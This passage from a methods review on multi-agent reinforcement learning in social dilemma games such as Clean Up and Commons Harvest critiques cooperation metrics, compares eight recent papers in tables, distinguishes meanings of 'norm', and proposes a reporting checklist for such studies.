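$$U = \frac{1}{T}\sum_i R_i, \qquad E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i\sum_j |R_i-R_j|}{2N\sum_i R_i}, \qquad S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i t_i, \qquad P = N - \frac{1}{T}\sum_i D_i.$$

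Efficiency, $U$, is the collective return per step. Equality, $E$, is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality. Sustainability, $S$, is high if the group is still eating late in the episode. Peace, $P$, is the average number of agents in play.

The equality score depends on the divisor in its formula. Perolat and colleagues divide by $N$, which makes the lowest possible value of $E$ $1/N$, so two agents score 0.5 even if one of them gets everything. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, divide by $N-1$, so the same pair would score 0. Equality can also be perfect in a group that achieves nothing. In one of Gallego's comparison runs, every agent cleaned the river and none ate, which gave an equality of 1.00 and an efficiency of −2.87.

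A group can score well on sustainability ($S$) without restraint. Five orchard agents that stand still for 900 steps and then strip every tree have an $S$ above 900, while a group that harvests steadily for 1,000 steps has an $S$ of about 500. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for ten agents trained on a harvest game in which five got 0.5 per apple and five got 1.5. With a penalty for unequal rewards, the low-reward agents stopped moving, and the others scored high on sustainability because they had the remaining apples to themselves.

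Peace is the most misleading of the four as evidence about norms. Suppose one orchard group zaps any agent that takes a tree's last apple. This happens 40 times per episode, and each zap removes the offender for 25 steps, so the group loses 1,000 agent-steps and its peace is 4 out of 5. Another group strips every tree and never zaps anyone, so its peace is 5. Researchers who treat high peace as good count enforcement as a fault. In games where a zap fines its target but leaves it in play, $P$ always equals $N$.

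Demir and colleagues describe peace as a measure of defecting behaviour. But in their harvest game, they class a zap as defection only if its target was not itself defecting, and neither peace nor their count of zaps per agent makes that distinction. They do report both measures separately for each type of agent, which is more informative. In one condition, both types zapped equally often, but high-reward agents spent more time out of play. Demir and colleagues infer that low-reward agents were targeting them. The same figures could arise if high-reward agents mostly zapped one another, so a table of who zapped whom would be needed to tell which happened.

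Two newer measures show how a group divides its rewards. The lowest return is $\min_i R_i$, and Nash welfare, described earlier, is a kind of geometric mean. For Escape Room, Mohamed and colleagues first add 5 to every agent's average return, so that an agent averaging −1 does not count the same as one averaging 0. Nash welfare is then about 7.0 when the same three agents always pull the lever and 8.4 when the agents rotate, although the collective return is 17 in both cases.

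Wei and colleagues measure work as well as reward. If $L_i$ is the number of steps in which agent $i$ uses its cleaning beam, their contribution and "mutual" measures are

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_i L_i, \qquad M = 1 - \frac{\sum_i\sum_j |L_i-L_j|}{2(N-1)\sum_i L_i}.$$

$M$ is 0 if one agent does all the cleaning and 1 if all do the same amount. In a two-player version of Clean Up, agents trained with a preference for altruism and fairness had a $C$ of 0.30 and an $M$ of 0.74. Agents trained on the group's average reward cleaned almost as much ($C$ = 0.28), but one agent did all of it, and the pair earned 42% less. Guo and colleagues use a related measure for their teams of five language models. It runs from 1 if one agent does all the cleaning to 5 if all share it equally.

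These measures are closer to compliance because they count acts instead of rewards. But an agent raises $C$ even when it fires its beam at clean water, and neither formula counts the times an agent could have cleaned but did not. An $M$ of 0 might come from free-riding or from a rule that assigns the job to one agent.

### Eight recent papers

The eight papers compared below come from a search for work from 2025 and 2026 on cooperation in Clean Up, Commons Harvest and closely related environments. This is a convenience sample, so it cannot show how common any practice is in the field. Wei and colleagues' paper has a 2022 conference reference but appeared online in July 2026.

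In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) let neighbouring agents exchange rewards. In *Achieving Collective Welfare in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Suggestion Sharing*, Jin, Wei and Montana (2025) have each agent tell others what it would like them to do. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) studies a fairness objective in Clean Up at several levels of altruism. An empty cell implies nothing either way.

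| Paper | Independent runs | Networks | Added rewards | Selfish baseline | Unfamiliar partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohamed and colleagues | 8, after tuning on 3 others | Separate | Social preferences | Yes | Not in the main experiments |
| Wei and colleagues | 10 in Clean Up, 1 in Harvest | Separate | Altruism and fairness | Yes | No |
| Gallego | 2 per condition | One program for all | None, but the search maximises a group score | Programs that a language model wrote under a hand-designed setup | No, self-play |
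| Altmann and colleagues | 20 | Separate | Exchanged rewards | Yes | Not in the main experiments |
| Demir and colleagues | | Separate | Fairness terms | Yes | Not in the main experiments |
| Jin and colleagues | | Separate | None, but a penalty for ignoring suggestions | | |
| Guo and colleagues | 3 configurations, 5 trials each | Copies of one language model | None | Script that eats at once | |
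| *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* | | | Fairness objective | | |

The same papers differ in what they measure and in how they word their conclusions.

| Paper | Distribution of returns or work | Compliance or sanctions | Words for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohamed and colleagues | Lowest return, Nash welfare, shares of cleaning | Fines included in returns | "cooperative behavior" |
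| Wei and colleagues | Equality, $M$ | None | "mutual cooperation" |
| Gallego | Equality, lowest return | Peace | "cooperation", "fairness mechanism" |
| Altmann and colleagues | Equality | Peace | "cooperation" |
| Demir and colleagues | Returns by type of agent | Peace and zaps by type of agent | "cooperative policies" |
| Jin and colleagues | | | "collective welfare", "cooperation" |
| Guo and colleagues | Gini coefficient, number of cleaners | | "social adaptation" |
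| *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* | Group fairness | | "cooperation", "fairness" |

These papers mostly limit their conclusions to cooperation, fairness or welfare, and the return and its distribution are relevant evidence for those claims. However, no filled cell contains a count of violations per opportunity or a comparison of zaps after violations with zaps after compliance, so a reader would have little evidence from which to infer a norm.

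Wei and colleagues show why results for each run are useful. They called an agent a cleaner if it used its cleaning beam at least 50 times in a 1,000-step episode. In a hard version of Clean Up, where the beam failed half the time, both agents were cleaners in nine of ten runs. In the normal version, both were cleaners in six runs, and in the other four one agent did nearly all the cleaning. An average return would have hidden that split. In Harvest, they trained every method on the same single seed. By the bound used earlier, one successful run is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. They also acknowledge that their agents tend not to punish free-riders, which is a reason not to call the result an enforced norm.

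In Altmann and colleagues' paper, the word "cooperation" needs a qualification. Their prisoner's dilemma pays −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, 0 to a lone defector and −3 to a lone cooperator. After the exchange, the last two payoffs swap places:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, game's own reward | −1 | −3 |
| Defect, game's own reward | 0 | −2 |
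| Cooperate, after the exchange | −1 | 0 |
| Defect, after the exchange | −3 | −2 |

Each agent now does better by cooperating whatever the other does, so the agents cooperate in the original game but face no dilemma in the rewards they learn from. Altmann and colleagues prove this and describe it as ordinary reward design. They also discuss "compliance" at length, by which they mean taking part honestly in the exchange. In Harvest they measure cooperation by sustainability, which Mohamed and colleagues raised in a control that only rescaled each agent's own reward.

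Jin and colleagues shortened the episodes of both games to 100 steps to save training time. An apple left unpicked then has much less time to benefit the agents than in a 1,000-step episode, so the temptation to pick it may differ from that in the standard game. Readers need a selfish baseline with the same episode length to interpret the returns.

### Three meanings of "norm"

Authors who do use the word "norm" may mean something weaker than a shared classification. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) notes that classical studies of emergence treated norms as regularities that are not written into any single agent's code. Under that definition, any stable habit in the orchard would count as a norm.

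*The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) builds on a tradition that treats norms as correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, each player receives a signal about what to do, such as a traffic light, and no player gains by ignoring it if the others follow theirs. This definition is stricter than one that counts any regularity in behaviour as a norm, and it would exclude those of Gallego's programs in which an agent loses reward by cleaning and would do better to stop. But it doesn't require sanctions, or that anyone regard ignoring the signal as an offence.

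A third usage applies the word "norm" to something the designers supplied. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) compares agents in a game between a pedestrian and a vehicle. One agent learned from the task reward alone. Another was also rewarded for being predictable, for aligning its values with the other player's, and for taking account of who had the advantage. The paper treats these three principles as a representation of social norms. The second agent did better, so the added rewards helped, but this is no evidence that the agents share a classification of conduct that could change.

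None of these usages is wrong, but readers cannot tell which one an author means unless the paper defines it. Describing the mechanism plainly avoids the problem. For example, *Gossip Agents* (2026) summarises Perolat and colleagues' result as sustainability achieved by excluding competitors rather than by voluntary restraint.

### What existing standards cover

*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022) is the closest thing to a reporting standard for these papers on multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL). It recommends reporting all settings and code-level optimisations, the computing power used, results on every task, and ablations (repeat experiments with one component removed). Average scores should come with 95% intervals, and the raw data and code should be public. The protocol is for agents with a common goal, and it refers readers to other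 work, including Melting Pot, for games with conflicting interests.

These items help guard against mistaking luck for a real effect, and ablations can show whether an added reward mattered. The protocol's reporting list omits how returns are distributed, who sanctions whom, and how agents behave with strangers. Melting Pot tests agents with strangers but scores those tests by average return. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* gives statistical advice on the uncertainty of such scores, whatever they measure.

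Recent work in neighbouring fields shows why papers should state what their seeds control. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for automated cyber-defence, found that the standard evaluation fixed the environment's randomness but not the randomness in the agents' choices. The same two-episode test, repeated with the same seeds, returned −196.5 and then −181. Papers should report this variation between repeated evaluations separately from the variation between training runs. *MC-EvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents in the video game Minecraft, states that its five seeds vary the agent's randomness but not the map, so readers know that the results do not cover other maps.

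Listing every run is also practical. *Territory Paint Wars* (2026), which studies a competitive game, reports results for all ten seeds. Win rates against a random opponent ranged from 55.7% to 93.9%, and the paper notes that the two weakest runs were still improving. An earlier version of the agents won about half its games in self-play while its win rate against the random opponent fell to 21.6%.

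### A short reporting list

Each item below addresses one rival explanation. The last column compares the item with the cooperative protocol, Melting Pot and the statistical advice.

| Rival explanation | What to report | Existing standards |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity between individuals | Whether agents can recognise one another, and whether each sanction came from a victim or a bystander | Not covered |
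| Layout of the environment | How selfish agents do on the same map, with the same group size, starting positions and episode length | Not specifically covered |
| Identical or co-trained policies | Which agents share a network or base model, and what each side earns with partners from another run | Melting Pot tests strangers but scores only the agents under test |
| Shaped rewards | The game's own reward without added terms, and what happens when learning continues after the terms are removed | Ablations cover part of this |
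| Luck or unfinished training | The outcome of every run, how the runs were selected, and whether longer training changes the result | Intervals and raw data cover part of this |

To test agents with partners from another run, authors can usually reuse their own seeds. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) compared eleven implementations and found that agents coordinated equally well with partners from another implementation and partners from another seed. This supports testing across seeds alone, at least for the coordination methods it studied. The paper also warns that a few bad seeds can distort the average when every seed plays every other. With ten seeds, three of them bad, 24 of the 45 pairings include a bad seed. Authors should therefore report the full matrix of pairwise results. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) does so for driving agents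 from five seeds, whose cross-play results closely matched self-play.

A paper that meets all five items makes rival explanations less plausible, but it has not measured a norm. To measure one, it also needs violations per opportunity, the relation between violations and sanctions, and a change in the classification.

### Matching the words to the evidence

Apart from "convention", each row below adds to the evidence in the rows above it.

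| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| High collective return | "High joint reward" |
| Selfish agents earn much less in the same game, the game is a dilemma, and the paper shows who bears the cost | "Cooperation in these runs" |
| Most of a reasonable number of new runs give the same result | "This method usually produces cooperation" |
| Agents also cooperate with partners from other runs | "Cooperation with unfamiliar partners" |
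| Runs settle on different patterns that fail when mixed | "Convention" |
| Agents rarely take opportunities to break a candidate rule, and sanctions mostly follow violations | "Behaviour consistent with an enforced norm" |
| Conduct and sanctions both follow when researchers change the classification | "Norm-following" |

The order of the tests is partly a matter of convenience. Norms can be local, so a group may fail with unfamiliar partners and still pass the last test. A paper reporting this result should claim a norm within that group, but not one that extends to unfamiliar partners.

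If agents learned from added rewards, the description should mention those rewards. "Agents trained to value others' rewards cooperate" is accurate for several of the eight papers and more informative than "cooperation emerges". Likewise, Gallego's result is best described as a program that schedules cleaning fairly.

### Costs and reasonable omissions

Much of the list takes almost no extra work to report. Researchers already know which agents share a network and which rewards they added, and they can plot every run instead of only the mean. Counting opportunities, violations, and who sends and receives zaps takes some code but no further training.

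Tests with partners from other runs also take little compute. Mohamed and colleagues trained each Clean Up group for 5 million steps, so their eight final runs for one method took 40 million. Putting one agent from each run into each of the other seven groups gives 56 combinations. Running each combination for 50 episodes of 1,000 steps would take 2.8 million steps, or 7% of that total, with no further training.

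Removing an added reward is more expensive. If each of the eight groups continued for half its original training time, the test would add 20 million steps. Training new groups under a different classification could double the original cost. Researchers can sometimes economise by using the same seeds in both conditions and comparing the results pair by pair, a design that *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) examines for economic simulations. If results in each condition have variance $\sigma^2$ and the correlation between paired results is $\rho$, the variance of a difference is

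$$2\sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

At $\rho = 0.5$, half as many pairs give the same precision. This advantage disappears if small early differences make the outcomes of paired runs unrelated, which can easily happen when several agents learn together.

What a paper needs to report depends on what it claims. A paper that proposes a learning method and claims only higher joint reward can omit partner tests and sanction counts, but it should still report the game's own reward, a fair baseline and the result of each run. If agents cannot sanction one another, the sanction items do not apply. Using only a few runs may be justified for teams of expensive language models, provided that the authors publish the full logs and describe only the teams they observed. A paper that uses "norm" in the strict sense should include the change of classification even if it is expensive, since authors who lack the money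 for it can use a weaker word.

Game designers could save everyone some of this work. The cooperative protocol argues that environment designers should help to set evaluation standards, because some choices are better not left to individual authors. A version of Commons Harvest could come with a selfish baseline for each map and a log of every agent's position, action and target. The log should not be limited to one rule chosen in advance, because a group may punish something the game's designers did not think of.
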